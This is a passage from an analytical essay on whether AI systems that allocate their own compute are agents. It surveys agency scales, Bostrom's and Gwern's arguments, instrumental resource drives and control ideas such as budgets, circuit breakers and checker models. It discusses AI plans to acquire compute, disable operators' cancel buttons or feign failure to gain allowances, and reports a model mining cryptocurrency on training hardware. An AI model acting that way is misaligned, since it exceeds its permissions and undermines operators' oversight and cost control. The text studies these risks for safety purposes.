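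A good test of adaptation would vary the prices. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable design, in which every request comes with a fixed budget and a list of the tools available at that moment, with their current prices. An evaluator could also reverse the usual link between length and price, as in the example of the heater that cools. Suppose a provider charges $2 for a job that uses under 20,000 tokens and $1 for a job that uses more. A model that understood this pricing would sometimes write more to save money, while a model that had only learned to associate prices with brevity would write less.

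So a frozen language model can pass a version of Kenton and colleagues' test if the change appears in its prompt and responding to a prompt counts as adapting. So far, the models tested have roughly followed stated lengths but responded poorly to stated prices.

### The choices behind a verdict

Whether responding to a prompt counts as adapting is the kind of question that Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, think no experiment can settle. They argue that nobody can tell whether a system has agency without first making several choices that the system itself doesn't determine. They call these choices a reference frame. The paper takes its four conditions for agency largely from a definition that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde published in 2009: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behavior to pursue that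 goal. (The original definition combines the last two, which Abel and colleagues say makes no difference to their argument.)

Suppose a language model runs under a scheduler and tends to use up to 30,000 tokens on a hard question. The scheduler allows this when few requests are waiting, but stops each run at 8,000 tokens when many are.

An observer could draw the boundary around the model alone or around both programs. Abel and colleagues mention the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick, which an observer might treat as part of the person or of the surroundings. The limit of 8,000 comes from outside the system if the boundary contains only the model, but if it contains both programs, the system has shortened its own work because other people are waiting. An observer could also leave out the random number generator that helps pick the tokens, and then some of the variation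 in length would come from outside the model.

On the source of the action, they cite Kenton and colleagues, who concede that their method depends on which variables the observer includes. If the causal model omits a real decision, the method labels that decision's immediate effects as decisions. An evaluator who records only questions and token counts would therefore treat the token count as the decision. Adding the scheduler's limit as a variable might show that, at busy times, the limit was the decision and the model's token count was an effect of it.

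Finding a goal that fits a system's behavior is too easy. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the room to 20 degrees", and any behavior is optimal if every outcome is worth zero. The model and scheduler could have the goal of answering accurately, keeping the queue short, or stopping at 8,000 tokens when busy. An observer needs a further principle to choose among these. Abel and colleagues suggest that the observer could use Dennett's, which is to pick whichever description is most useful for explanation or prediction.

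The frozen policy can be described as either adaptive or fixed. The model and scheduler seem to adapt because they give shorter answers to the same questions at busy times, but they also apply one unchanging function that takes a question and a queue and returns an amount of compute. The same two descriptions fit the engineer's extra clause for the autoscaler and a language model's response to a stated price. Abel and colleagues argue that whether a policy counts as adaptive depends on which changes in behavior the observer has decided are meaningful.

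If Abel and colleagues are right that agency depends on a frame of reference, saying that a self-allocating model "is an agent" is incomplete, much as "the passenger is moving" is incomplete for someone asleep on a train. The difference between moving and keeping still is real, because once the observer has specified the track or the seat, the answer is a matter of fact. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work, but even a proof would show only that judgments about agency need a frame.

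They also call the choices arbitrary, which is true only for someone with no purpose in mind. A customer who rents the model and can't alter the scheduler has good reason to draw the boundary around both the model and the scheduler, because that combination is what the customer buys and can replace. The company that runs the scheduler has good reason to separate them. Kenton and colleagues' modeling advice narrows the choice further by recommending variables that matter to the investigator and that the investigator knows how to measure and change. Token price, queue length and tokens used qualify, but "what the model really wants" doesn't.

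Within a frame like that, systems can differ in kind. Suppose the boundary contains whatever runs on the customer's behalf, the goal is accurate answers at low cost, and adaptation means changing the amount of compute when someone states a new price. Merge sort lacks this property because it makes the same comparisons whatever the stated price. A model has the property if it shortens its work when tokens become expensive but not when someone quotes a flat fee.

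A verdict that changes between frames equally suited to the same purpose would undermine a difference in kind. Merge sort fails under almost any frame that leaves its programmer outside the boundary. The verdict on Qwen3-8B is less stable. Even if a stated budget counts as a consequence, the model's 70% increase in tokens passes if any change in the right direction is enough, but fails if the increase must be close to the fourfold one requested in the prompt. An operator deciding how far to rely on the model would learn more from the two token counts than from either verdict.

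## Where does the system fall on graded scales of agency?

Many researchers now grade AI systems by how agent-like they are instead of sorting them into tools and agents. Wooldridge and Jennings had already distinguished a weak notion of agency from a stronger one in 1995, according to *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025). The weak notion covered autonomy, perception, initiative and communication with other agents, and the stronger one added human-like properties such as belief and intention.

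Current products give a more practical reason to treat agency as a matter of degree. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used systems and finds that autonomy can vary a great deal within one product. In ordinary chat, the user directs every step, while in a "deep research" mode the same product may work for a long time while the user only watches. Classifying the whole product as either an agent or not an agent would therefore be wrong about one of these modes.

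### What the scales measure

The first edition of that index covered 67 systems available at the end of 2024. To decide what to include, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, used four properties that Chan and colleagues had introduced in 2023:

- **Underspecification:** the system can reach a goal without precise instructions on how to do it.
- **Directness of impact:** its actions affect the world with little or no human mediation.
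- **Goal-directedness:** it acts as if it were pursuing an objective.
- **Long-term planning:** it works out an approach, makes a plan and carries out the plan step by step.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade several properties on separate five-level scales, three of which Lassiter and Bent (2026) reproduce in *Defining AI Agents*. The autonomy scale, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted from one for self-driving cars, runs from automating one task under direct oversight to doing everything without oversight. The generality scale runs from a single game to the full range of human cognitive tasks. The goal complexity scale runs from pursuing one goal fairly directly to generating new goals independently.

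*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* grades a system by what is left for its user to do:

| Level | User's role | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans, and the system acts only on request or with approval |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any point |
| L3 | Consultant | The system does most of the work and asks for expertise and preferences |
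| L4 | Approver | The system involves the user only when it is stuck or needs approval |
| L5 | Observer | The user can read the logs and press an emergency off switch |

Lassiter and Bent organize their survey of evaluation methods around five dimensions. Environmental interaction is how well a system perceives and changes its surroundings. Learning and adaptation is how well it improves and adjusts its behavior. Autonomy is its capacity to work without outside guidance, and goal-directed behavior is its ability to form, understand and achieve objectives. Temporal coherence is whether its memory, context and intent stay consistent over time.

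### Is control over compute on any scale?

None of these scales explicitly lists control over compute as a power a system can have. Some imply it, and others treat compute only as a resource the system uses up.

| Scale | Where compute comes in | Control over compute |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues' four properties | Nowhere in the definitions | Implied by underspecification |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's three scales | As something that complex goals require | Implied by autonomy |
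| The five user roles | Nowhere directly, though L4 users can set conditions for approval | Implied by autonomy |
| Lassiter and Bent's five dimensions | As cost, efficiency and consistency | Absent as a power |

The four properties imply self-allocated compute because choosing how much to compute is part of choosing how to reach a goal. The compute field in each entry of the first index covers what the developer used to build the system, not what the system may use when it runs.

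At level 4 of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's goal-complexity scale, planning and carrying out a goal takes a very large amount of computational resources. But this describes how much compute the goal requires, and a person could have assigned all of it in advance.

The user-role paper separates autonomy from agency, which it defines as the capacity to form an intention and act on it. A program that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. Giving a system a tool for renting servers would therefore increase its agency. The five levels grade only autonomy, so they would reflect whether the system asks before using the tool, but not whether it has the tool.

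Lassiter and Bent's survey has the most material on compute, mainly formulas for measuring waste. One formula divides the tokens and tool calls a system uses by the number of tasks it completes, so the result is the same whether a person or the model chose the number of tokens.

Another formula measures resource consistency, meaning how similar a system's use of resources is when it repeats a task. For a single resource on a single task, it is:

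consistency = e^(−standard deviation ÷ mean)

Zheng and colleagues timed three runs of one task, which averaged 294 seconds with a standard deviation of about 95 and so score 0.72 out of 1. But the formula compares repeated runs of the same task, so a model that always wrote exactly 50 tokens for an easy question and 30,000 for a hard one would score a perfect 1. The score would not reflect the difference in length between the two questions' answers, which is why people call such a model self-allocating.

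The survey comes closest to self-allocation in its suggestions for future research. Some agents combine a fast layer that reacts by rule with a slower one that deliberates. Lassiter and Bent recommend measuring both the balance between the layers and the spare time the agent has to deliberate. But they still describe designers assigning compute to the two layers in advance.

### Three systems on two scales

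The user-role and goal-complexity scales can order the same systems very differently. Take a chess engine that plays in a tournament and manages its own clock, a reasoning model that answers questions in a chat window and picks its own thinking length, and an orchestrator that may spend $500 on rented servers before it has to ask for more. The published descriptions suggest these placements, though someone could reasonably argue for a level higher or lower in places:

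| System | User's role | Goal complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | L5: during a game, the operator can only watch or stop it | Level 2: it has one goal and needs a long sequence of moves to reach it |
| Reasoning model | L1: it works when asked, and the user decides what to do with the answer | Level 3: it can split a proof into lemmas and work through them |
| Orchestrator | L4: it involves a person only for approval or when it is stuck | Level 4: it has to balance and order many subtasks, some of them hard |

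The chess engine ranks first for autonomy and last for goal complexity. It would drop from L5 to L1 if it only displayed its moves for a person to play, even though its search and clock rule would be the same.

The goal-complexity scale is also hard to apply to chess. Its first two levels typically cover problems in the class P, which a program can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Chess generalized to boards of any size is outside P. The engine's single goal therefore suggests level 2, but the difficulty of the computation suggests a higher level.

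Ranking these systems by goal complexity gives the same order as ranking them on the six degrees of control over compute, where the chess engine follows a hand-written rule, the model follows a learned policy and the orchestrator has delegated authority. The match is a coincidence. If the engine's owner connected it to a cloud account with no spending limit, it could run up an enormous bill, but neither of its scores would change, because it would still have one goal and its operator would still only watch.

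If an evaluator applied the user roles to compute alone, the reasoning model would move from L1 to about L5, because the user can't advise it on how long to think and can only wait or cancel. The orchestrator would stay at L4 because it has to ask before spending more than $500. The model would then rank above the orchestrator, even though the orchestrator can spend far more money, because the levels measure how rarely a system has to ask, not how much it can spend.

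### Where the scores mislead

The cutoffs on these scales are somewhat arbitrary. To qualify for the second index, a system must reliably manage at least three tool calls by itself, have write access to a computer, and reach at least L2. An index needs a rule for what to include, but a system that can manage three tool calls isn't importantly different from one that can manage two.

Different cutoffs also produce different lists of agents. The first index included OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model the company had announced but not yet released, under a clause that allowed exceptions. The second index required write access, which would exclude a model that only returns text, however well it managed its own thinking.

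The same degree of autonomy can have different numbers on different scales. Staufer and colleagues treat Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's "intermediate autonomy", level 3 of 5, as equivalent to L2 on the user-role scale. A system with intermediate autonomy does most tasks independently but relies on a person for critical decisions. That sounds closer to L3, where the system does most of the work and consults the user. Someone who reads only "level 3" in a vendor's document can't tell how much supervision the vendor means.

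Properties can also vary independently, as the program with the calculator shows. Bent rates a standard robot vacuum as intermediate in autonomy and temporal coherence, at the lowest level in goal-directed behavior, and weakest of all in learning. An average of these ratings would not accurately describe any of them. Bent notes that the dimensions affect one another, since better memory, for example, allows longer plans. But they don't vary together reliably enough for one to stand in for the rest.

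The most serious problem for someone approving a system is that a single score can hide which powers the system has. One orchestrator might rent servers freely but need approval for every email, while another has the opposite permissions. Both are at L4, but the first could run up a huge bill and the second could embarrass the company in front of customers.

A system's compute budget may affect its score. The user-role paper proposes testing a system first without help and then with increasing amounts of it, until the system reaches a chosen success rate. A system that reaches that rate without help counts as L5. Suppose the required rate is 80%, and a system working alone succeeds on 60% of tasks with $5 of compute per task and on 90% with $50. It would be at L5 with the larger budget and at a lower level with the smaller one. If it could raise its own budget, it could also raise its measured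 autonomy, so evaluators would need to state the budget cap alongside the level.

### Permissions come in degrees

Supporters of graded scales can reply that policy needs them because permissions vary by degree. A company can let an orchestrator spend nothing, $50 or $5,000, require approval for every server or only the first, and end the permission after an hour or a month. The company can't choose among these limits just by classifying the orchestrator as an agent. Bent similarly recommends that regulators use graded dimensions to write more precise rules.

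*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests having an outside body test a system and issue a certificate stating the highest level at which it may operate, given its model, tools and surroundings. The developer would have to renew the certificate if any of these changed. Giving an orchestrator a tool for renting servers would therefore trigger a new review even if its level stayed the same, which is an advantage over a one-time label.

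The paper also argues that systems below the top level can be dangerous. An L4 system that can earn money or rent servers once somebody clicks "approve" poses similar risks to an L5 system that can do so by itself.

The reply is right about permissions, but it supports a separate scale for each permission better than a single scale of agency. A certificate that gave only "L4" would be the same for an orchestrator that asks before spending $50 and one that asks before spending $50,000. The person approving the system needs to see the dollar amount and could use it without deciding how much of an agent the system is.

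### Has "agent" become too loose to use?

Bent argues that researchers now use the word "agent" so broadly that it hinders their work. Two papers at the same AI conference had the word in their titles, one about several language models working together on medical decisions and the other about programs that learned games such as hide-and-seek. As a result, benchmarks for "agents" test different things, and Bent worries that policymakers will base rules on obsolete or incomplete definitions.

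Bent proposes three minimum requirements for an agent. It must take actions that change its environment in a meaningful, lasting and measurable way. It must pursue goals by planning and carrying out several steps, and adapt those goals to its environment. It must also keep and update a record of the state of its environment, and retain that record between interactions. Systems that meet all three requirements are then graded on five dimensions, which Lassiter and Bent later used for their survey.

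Bent acknowledges the objection that a strict definition could discourage useful research, but argues that the current broad use of "agent" already does more harm than good. The requirements still leave much to judgment, since people can disagree about which changes are "meaningful". Bent treats language models with tools as borderline cases whose classification depends on how developers build them.

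A reasoning model that picks its own thinking length but has no tools and no memory between questions would probably not qualify as an agent. It does best on goals, because it may plan and carry out a proof in several steps, though varying how many tokens it uses wouldn't by itself show that it plans. It fails on memory because it starts each question afresh.

The system also doesn't seem to change its environment in the sense Bent requires, since Bent gives basic chatbots as an example of systems that don't. Bent does allow for abstract environments, such as a space of mathematical theorems, when grading how well systems interact with their surroundings, so adding a proved lemma to the model's working notes might count as a change. But merge sort would then also meet the requirement, because it changes a list that other programs can read, and the requirement would exclude almost nothing.

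The case for calling the tournament chess engine an agent is stronger. Its moves change the game, it plans several moves ahead, and it keeps track of the position and the clock from one turn to the next. The reasoning model could probably qualify too if its developer gave it lasting memory and permission to edit files, even if a person fixed the number of tokens it used on each question.

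## Does managing its own search turn a tool into an agent?

The scales mostly grade a system by what its designers gave it, such as tools, memory and permission to act. In chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a powerful enough program might also come to behave like an agent because of how it searches for answers, even if everyone involved wanted a tool. In his argument, the program manages computing power and might also set out to get more of it.

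### Bostrom's argument

In Bostrom's account, programmers have traditionally worked out how to do a task and coded each step. As AI improves, they could instead specify only what counts as success and leave the program to search for a solution, which it either carries out or reports.

The solution might satisfy the criterion in a way nobody intended, which can harm even a user who only receives a report and follows its advice. The search could also cause harm before it produces a report. A sophisticated program might plan its search, including which areas to explore first, what data to gather and how best to use its computing resources. Bostrom writes that a machine running such software may begin to seem "less like a mere tool and more like an agent".

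The program would evaluate these work plans by an internal criterion, such as a high enough chance of finding a solution in the time allowed. A plan that began by acquiring more computing resources and eliminating anyone who might interrupt could score well. Carrying out that plan could be catastrophic, even though the user had only asked a question. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes this passage at length and builds on it.

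The phrase "may begin to seem" is a fairly modest claim about resemblance. The catastrophe depends on a particular plan, and a program could manage its own search for years without finding that plan or being able to carry it out.

Bostrom thought the software of 2014 was far too weak to be dangerous in this way. A program would probably need an understanding of the world about as rich as an adult's even to conceive of such a plan, and more computing power alone wouldn't overcome the limits of the algorithms known then. This is much less reassuring now for plans that involve computing power, because current language models know how to rent a server, and the developers of one model, ROME, reported that it had used training hardware to mine cryptocurrency.

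### Four premises

Getting from "the program plans its search" to "the program acquires more compute" takes four premises:

1. The search covers ways of searching as well as answers.
2. Actions outside the program are among the options.
3. The scoring favors those actions.
4. Something can carry them out.

Here is how they apply to a chess engine with a clock rule, a reasoning model on a server with no tools or internet access, and an orchestrator with cloud credentials (login details that let it rent machines):

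| Premise | Chess engine | Reasoning model | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Searches over ways of searching | Barely: it chooses when to stop | Yes: it can plan a proof and change methods | Yes: it can also choose how many models to use |
| 2. Has outside actions as options | No: it has only chess moves and seconds | Only as text: it can write about renting a server | Yes: it can rent one |
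| 3. Scoring favors them | No: the score covers only the game | Probably not: a plan it can't carry out won't help it answer | Depends on what counts as a cost |
| 4. Something can carry them out | No | Only a reader who follows its advice | Yes, up to the account's limit |

The second premise is easy to misjudge, because a search can have options that its designer never listed. Bostrom describes an experiment in which researchers used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal, without the capacitor that engineers normally consider essential. The winning circuit used the tracks on its circuit board as an aerial to pick up radio signals from nearby computers, which it then amplified. The researchers hadn't listed radio as an option, but the search could find this design because it tested circuits on real hardware. The same design would have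 failed in a simulation that left out radio waves.

It is safer to judge a system by what it is connected to than by what its designer intended. In an example from Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018), people who teach chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants should expect that it may kill its opponent. The essay also raises doubts about whether a single, most general space of options for an intelligent system to search makes sense. If it doesn't, the options always depend on the particular system, and people can check at least some of them.

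The third premise depends on what the scoring leaves out. Suppose an orchestrator has ten hours to solve a problem. It has a 60% chance with its current machines, or 85% if it spends the first hour renting more. If only the chance of success counts, renting is better. But if a solution is worth $1,000 and the extra machines cost $400, renting is worth 0.85 × 1,000 − 400 = $450 on average, compared with $600 for using only the current machines. The orchestrator should rent only if the extra machines cost less than $250.

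A penalty for using more machines doesn't deter the other half of Bostrom's imagined plan, though, which is to stop the operators from cancelling the search. If operators cancel one run in ten, disabling the cancel button also raises the chance of finishing, and it uses hardly any compute. The operators have to rule that out separately.

Self-allocation supplies only the first of the four premises. The others depend on the system's connections, scoring and permissions, so managing its own search isn't enough to make a program an agent in the sense of something that carries out actions. Self-allocation matters more in a system that already has cloud credentials, because a system that searches for better ways to search could rent machines for a reason its author never considered. A fixed script with the same credentials would rent only what its author specified.

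Katja Grace, who led a LessWrong reading group on the book, also questioned whether a powerful tool has to be a search. Her notes, *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs*, give the example of a program that is told a user's plan and describes its main consequences. The program selects from a vast number of possible descriptions, but for accuracy and not for effect on the world. It might even transform the input directly into a description without comparing candidates. One commenter added that some searches are quite transparent. For example, someone who pauses a constraint solver halfway can predict its next steps exactly, even without knowing the answer it will reach. The same commenter worried more about searches that use neural networks, which are the kind companies now sell.

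Bostrom thinks that if powerful tools are likely to develop agent-like behavior anyway, it may be better to build an agent deliberately and keep its values separate from its beliefs, so that people know where to look for what it is trying to achieve. Language models don't keep their values in a separate place. But a developer can still follow some of this advice for compute by writing the price and the cap into ordinary software that an engineer can read, even if the model's response to them is learned.

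### Gwern's argument

Bostrom worries about agency that appears by accident, whereas *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that developers will add it on purpose because it works. Part of the argument is about speed. By Amdahl's law, the slowest part of a process limits how much people gain by speeding up the rest:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

Here h is the share of the original time that a person takes, and s is how many times faster the machine's part becomes. If the person's share is half, making the machine ten times faster gives a speedup of 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. The speedup can't exceed 2, however fast the machine becomes. The formula also applies when a person approves each request for more compute.

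The essay's more unusual claim is that systems which make choices will also be better at answering questions. It finds useful choices at several levels of a neural network, and each of them affects how the system uses compute:

| Level | What the system chooses | Effect on compute |
|---|---|---|
| A single answer | Which parts of the input to examine, and for how long | More for the parts that need it |
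| Training | Which examples to learn from | Less on examples it already handles well |
| Data | Which new examples to request | Fewer examples to process |
| Design | The size and structure of the network | More or less for every later answer |
| Environment | Which actions or experiments to try | More on promising lines |

A program that chooses its own data can need far fewer examples. Suppose it has to find the temperature, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a material fails. If it tests random temperatures, it needs about a thousand tests to narrow the answer down to a degree or two. If it always tests the middle of the remaining range, it needs only ten, because each test halves the range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The essay cites a general result that, for toy problems like this one, choosing the examples reduces the number needed from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε), where ε is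 the error the user will accept.

At the design level, the essay describes a hypothetical service to which customers upload their data and a formula for how much money each kind of error costs them. A network running on a large cluster would then try out designs for other networks, weighing the price of processor time against the customer's losses. This would be self-allocation on a large scale, since the system would decide how much compute to spend on designing a network and how much the finished network would use.

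This is good evidence that letting a system choose can improve its results, but weaker evidence that the system has become an agent in any sense that should worry people. The temperature program, for example, chooses its own experiments, but it is simple enough for a student to write in a dozen lines.

Gwern replies that no sharp boundary separates an algorithm from its environment. Many layers lie between a program's core and the outside world, and the program can do more if it can model and control more of them. Google Maps was Karnofsky's example of a tool, but the essay calls it a "secret agent" because drivers change the traffic by following its routes, and Google presumably tests variations to increase use of the service.

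That point holds for Google Maps together with the company and its users. But even if usefulness increases smoothly from one layer to the next, an operator doesn't have to extend permissions in the same way. The operator can let a model choose how long to think without letting it rent machines or redesign itself. Competition may tempt the operator to grant those powers later, but a person would still have to decide on each one separately.

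### Does an agent always do at least as well?

Gwern also offers what the essay calls a "trivial proof" that agents can match or beat tools. An agent can choose to take no action except to communicate, which makes it a tool. It can therefore do as well as the tool when acting doesn't help, and better when it does. In symbols, if T is the set of strategies open to the tool, A is the set open to the agent, and V is how well a strategy performs:

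if T ⊆ A, then max V over A ≥ max V over T

This is correct, since adding options can't make the best option worse. But it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and a real system has to find its strategy. To do that, according to the essay, the agent needs enough data to learn where acting doesn't help, and a long enough horizon for the gains from trying things out to outweigh the losses.

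The second condition can matter a lot for compute. Suppose a tool always computes for ten seconds and earns 5 points per task. A self-allocating version tries other durations during its first 100 tasks, averaging 3 points per task, and then settles on a policy that earns 5.5. It is 200 points behind when it stops experimenting and then gains half a point per task, so it needs another 400 tasks to catch up. On a 300-task job, the fixed-duration tool therefore earns more points.

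The benefit of choosing must also outweigh the computation used to choose, since estimating the value of a computation itself takes computation. In the proof, the agent's choice takes no computation.

The Atari experiment gives a rough empirical test. Compute DQN could have copied the ordinary DQN by holding every move for five frames, yet it did worse on some games. This is an imperfect counterexample, because the penalty for each decision meant that score wasn't its only objective. GPT-5.5's choices about when to search the web are perhaps a better counterexample, since they brought no benefit.

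V also has to include the harm an agent might do. If an orchestrator that can rent machines mistakenly runs up a $50,000 bill once in a thousand runs, the mistakes cost $50 per run on average. The operator should prefer a version that can't rent machines unless renting brings in more than that. This example doesn't contradict the proof, because a perfect agent would never make the mistake, but it shows that the proof is of little use for choosing between two imperfect products.

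The essay acknowledges that systems with more choices are harder to build and can need much more compute to train, but predicts that they will eventually win as hardware improves and tasks become more valuable. This forecast has done well for products. Its success doesn't show that every task needs the extra choices, or that choosing an amount of compute leads by itself to the other choices.

### Why compute is useful for almost any goal

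Omohundro's (2008) work helps explain why Bostrom's imagined plan starts with acquiring compute. In *The Basic AI Drives*, he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to acquire resources, among other tendencies, unless somebody explicitly counteracts this. Acquiring resources is an instrumental goal, meaning one that a system pursues because it helps with another goal. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, time, space, matter and energy could serve almost any goal, for instance by becoming extra hardware.

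Compute is especially versatile because it can improve the choice of actions for any goal. A better search helps a system find a proof, a delivery route or a cancer drug. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers.

Omohundro distinguishes using compute well from acquiring more of it. The abstract of an earlier paper, Omohundro (2007), describes self-improving systems as allocating their resources by a universal principle, and lists resource acquisition among four drives. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) calls the allocation rule the "resource balance principle", under which a system should divide its resources so that a little more would be equally useful in each of its parts.

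Suppose a system has ten processor-hours to divide between writing a proof and checking it. If one more hour of writing would add 3 points and one more hour of checking would add 1, the system should move time from checking to writing. Once an extra hour of either would add the same amount, such as 2 points, moving more time would not help.

The system has divided a fixed supply as well as it can without trying to get more. But it has also worked out that an eleventh hour would be worth 2 points. If it could get that hour by giving up fewer than 2 points, then by the same calculation it should. This is how allocating compute can lead to seeking it, though it matters only if the eleventh hour is available.

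Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, set out conditions under which an agent will take resources. They model the world as separate regions, some of which the agent may care nothing about. The agent will take resources from such a region if doing so yields at least as much as it uses up, and if the gains let it achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without them. In their toy world, an agent can burn bits of information for energy. It burns all, or all but one, of the bits in a region it doesn't care about, as long as there is enough useful work to do elsewhere.

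If the agent does care about the region, the theorem needs a larger gain:

best result elsewhere with the resources > best result elsewhere without them + the most it could lose in the region

Suppose the agent can achieve 10 without the resources and 14 with them, and the most it could lose by disturbing the region is 3. The gain of 4 is larger than the possible loss, so every best strategy takes something from the region. If the agent could lose 5, the theorem wouldn't determine whether the best strategies do this.

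The proof doesn't cover the use of compute to think better, which is the use that matters most for Bostrom's argument. The agent in the model always finds the best strategy, so extra compute couldn't improve its thinking. It would want resources because they allow more actions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that an incentive to acquire computing power might apply only to agents with limited reasoning, and they leave those agents to future work. Their model can represent compute crudely, for example by letting an agent act more often once it has certain resources, but they call this ad hoc.

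The theorem's conditions also show when a system would have no reason to seek compute. One that can't obtain more has no action that meets them, however useful more would be. If it also loses points for each unit it uses, it has a reason to leave some of its allowance unspent. The two safeguards do different jobs:

| | It can't get more compute | It can get more compute |
|---|---|---|
| **No charge for use** | Uses its allowance wherever that helps, perhaps all of it | Has a reason to get more whenever more would help |
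| **A charge for use** | Stops when further computing isn't worth the charge | Gets more while it is worth the charge, and has a reason to find compute that escapes the charge |

The bottom-right case deserves the most attention, because a company might think it had solved the problem by penalizing its orchestrator for using compute. Graves's networks learned to avoid a badly designed penalty while they kept computing. If an orchestrator's score falls only when it uses machines on the company's own account, it can use a customer's idle server without penalty. A penalty therefore works best when it covers all the compute the system can reach.

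### Limits on what a system may decide

In the discussion of Grace's notes, one commenter proposed asking a system to solve a problem using no more than a stated amount of energy and then halt, with a meter and a circuit breaker to enforce the limit. A one-kilowatt machine uses 3.6 megajoules an hour, so a limit of 36 megajoules would let it run for ten hours. The system could allocate its computation freely within those ten hours but couldn't run any longer.

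Bostrom also considers limiting a question-answering system to a fixed number of computing steps and to "designated resources". He worries that a very capable system might revise its basic picture of the world so thoroughly that its designers' definition of those resources no longer fits. The circuit breaker avoids this problem because it cuts the power regardless of how the program represents "resources". It doesn't limit energy used on other people's machines, so it must be combined with a closed network.

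Another commenter objected that a system could pretend to fail at hard questions, ask for a bigger allowance and use the surplus for something else. The first commenter replied that people could make the system hand over randomly chosen parts of a record of its computing, without letting it know in advance which parts. They did not settle whether anyone could still spot misuse in the record of a very complicated task.

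Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) rejects the assumption that very capable AI has to be one general system. Drexler proposes many services, each doing a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* links to the report and describes it as arguing that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency, the opposite of Gwern's own forecast. Bostrom had objected to an earlier form of Drexler's idea, arguing that the economy contains too many tasks, changing too quickly, for people to write special software for each. Drexler answers that developing new services can itself be a service.

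Under Drexler's plan, a person or another service would allot a route-planning service a minute of computing. The service could divide that minute among possible routes and stop early if it found a good one, but a second minute would require a new request. The plan therefore allows plenty of self-allocation within a task, but it doesn't let the service acquire compute.

The weak point is the scheduling service that hands out the budgets. If it can start any number of other services, a limit on each one doesn't limit the total. Moonshot's caps on individual sub-agents have the same problem. To stay within Drexler's design, the scheduler would need a budget covering everything it starts.

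*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing the goals as well. The proposed "Scientist AI" would explain observations and estimate how likely statements are to be true, with no objective of changing the world. Its training objective wouldn't depend on interaction with the world. The paper claims that more compute would make the system safer by bringing it closer to the training objective's single best solution. It says current systems, by contrast, tend to become more prone to deception as developers train them with more compute.

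This is an argument about a design, and nobody has tested it on the kind of system proposed. It also concerns compute that people supply. A Scientist AI could reasonably decide how long to refine an estimate within its allowance. If it arranged to get more machines to improve its accuracy, it would be acting on the world to reach a goal, which the design is supposed to prevent.

Bengio and Gwern disagree most directly about choosing data. Gwern counts picking the next experiment as a kind of agency, while Bengio and colleagues hold that a system can turn its probability estimates into good experimental designs without being an agent. Both can accept that choosing ten well-placed temperature tests beats running a thousand random ones. They differ over whether a system loses anything important if it only proposes the ten tests. When each laboratory test takes a week, waiting an hour for a person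 to approve the next one hardly matters. Gwern's point about speed is much stronger for decisions about compute that come every second.

Bengio and colleagues suggest that developers who build agents anyway give them narrower knowledge, a smaller range of actions and a shorter planning horizon. A smaller range of actions could simply mean removing the tool that rents machines. A shorter horizon restricts renting less directly. If renting takes an hour to set up and saves time only over the following three, a system that plans half an hour ahead has no reason to rent. It would also be bad at any job that needs a longer plan, so this limit could rule out much useful work.

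They would also have a Scientist AI check an agent's proposed actions. If an orchestrator proposed renting 500 servers, the checker might estimate a 3% chance of serious disruption to other users, and it would block the request if people had set the tolerance at 1%. The orchestrator could still decide how much compute to request and how to use its allowance. But the checker also needs compute, and if the orchestrator controlled that budget, it could leave too little for a careful check. The operator would have to set the checker's compute aside where the orchestrator can't spend it.

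## Does the system stay within the compute it was given?

When an AI system uses ten times as much compute as its owner expected, the cause is often a routine mistake rather than an attempt by the system to get more. In *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project*, Jacobs describes a system that used a Claude model to match author information with product listings. It ran 860% over budget, and nobody noticed for five months. Engineers at Amazon say that routine mistakes, which cost almost nothing in ordinary software, become very expensive when every request to a model costs money.

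Theft can produce the same kind of bill. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), a three-person agency that normally paid Amazon's cloud service, AWS, $10 to $15 a month was charged $14,000 for a single day. Thieves had copied the agency's access keys and were using them to run Claude, which only answered the requests it received.

So a large bill says little by itself about what the system was doing. An evaluator needs to ask:

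- Was there a cap, and what did it limit?
- Had anyone permitted this use?
- Did the extra compute serve the task?
- What else could explain it?

### Five servers for a hobby network

DN42 is a network on which hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure, mostly on small rented servers. On 9 May 2026, an AI agent acting for a user called JertLinc posted a message asking volunteers there to register it so that it could index the network. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reproduces the message. The agent set a deadline of the following week, when its AWS key would expire. It said its instructions prevented it from writing code in shared repositories, and the volunteers told it to ask its owner for permission.

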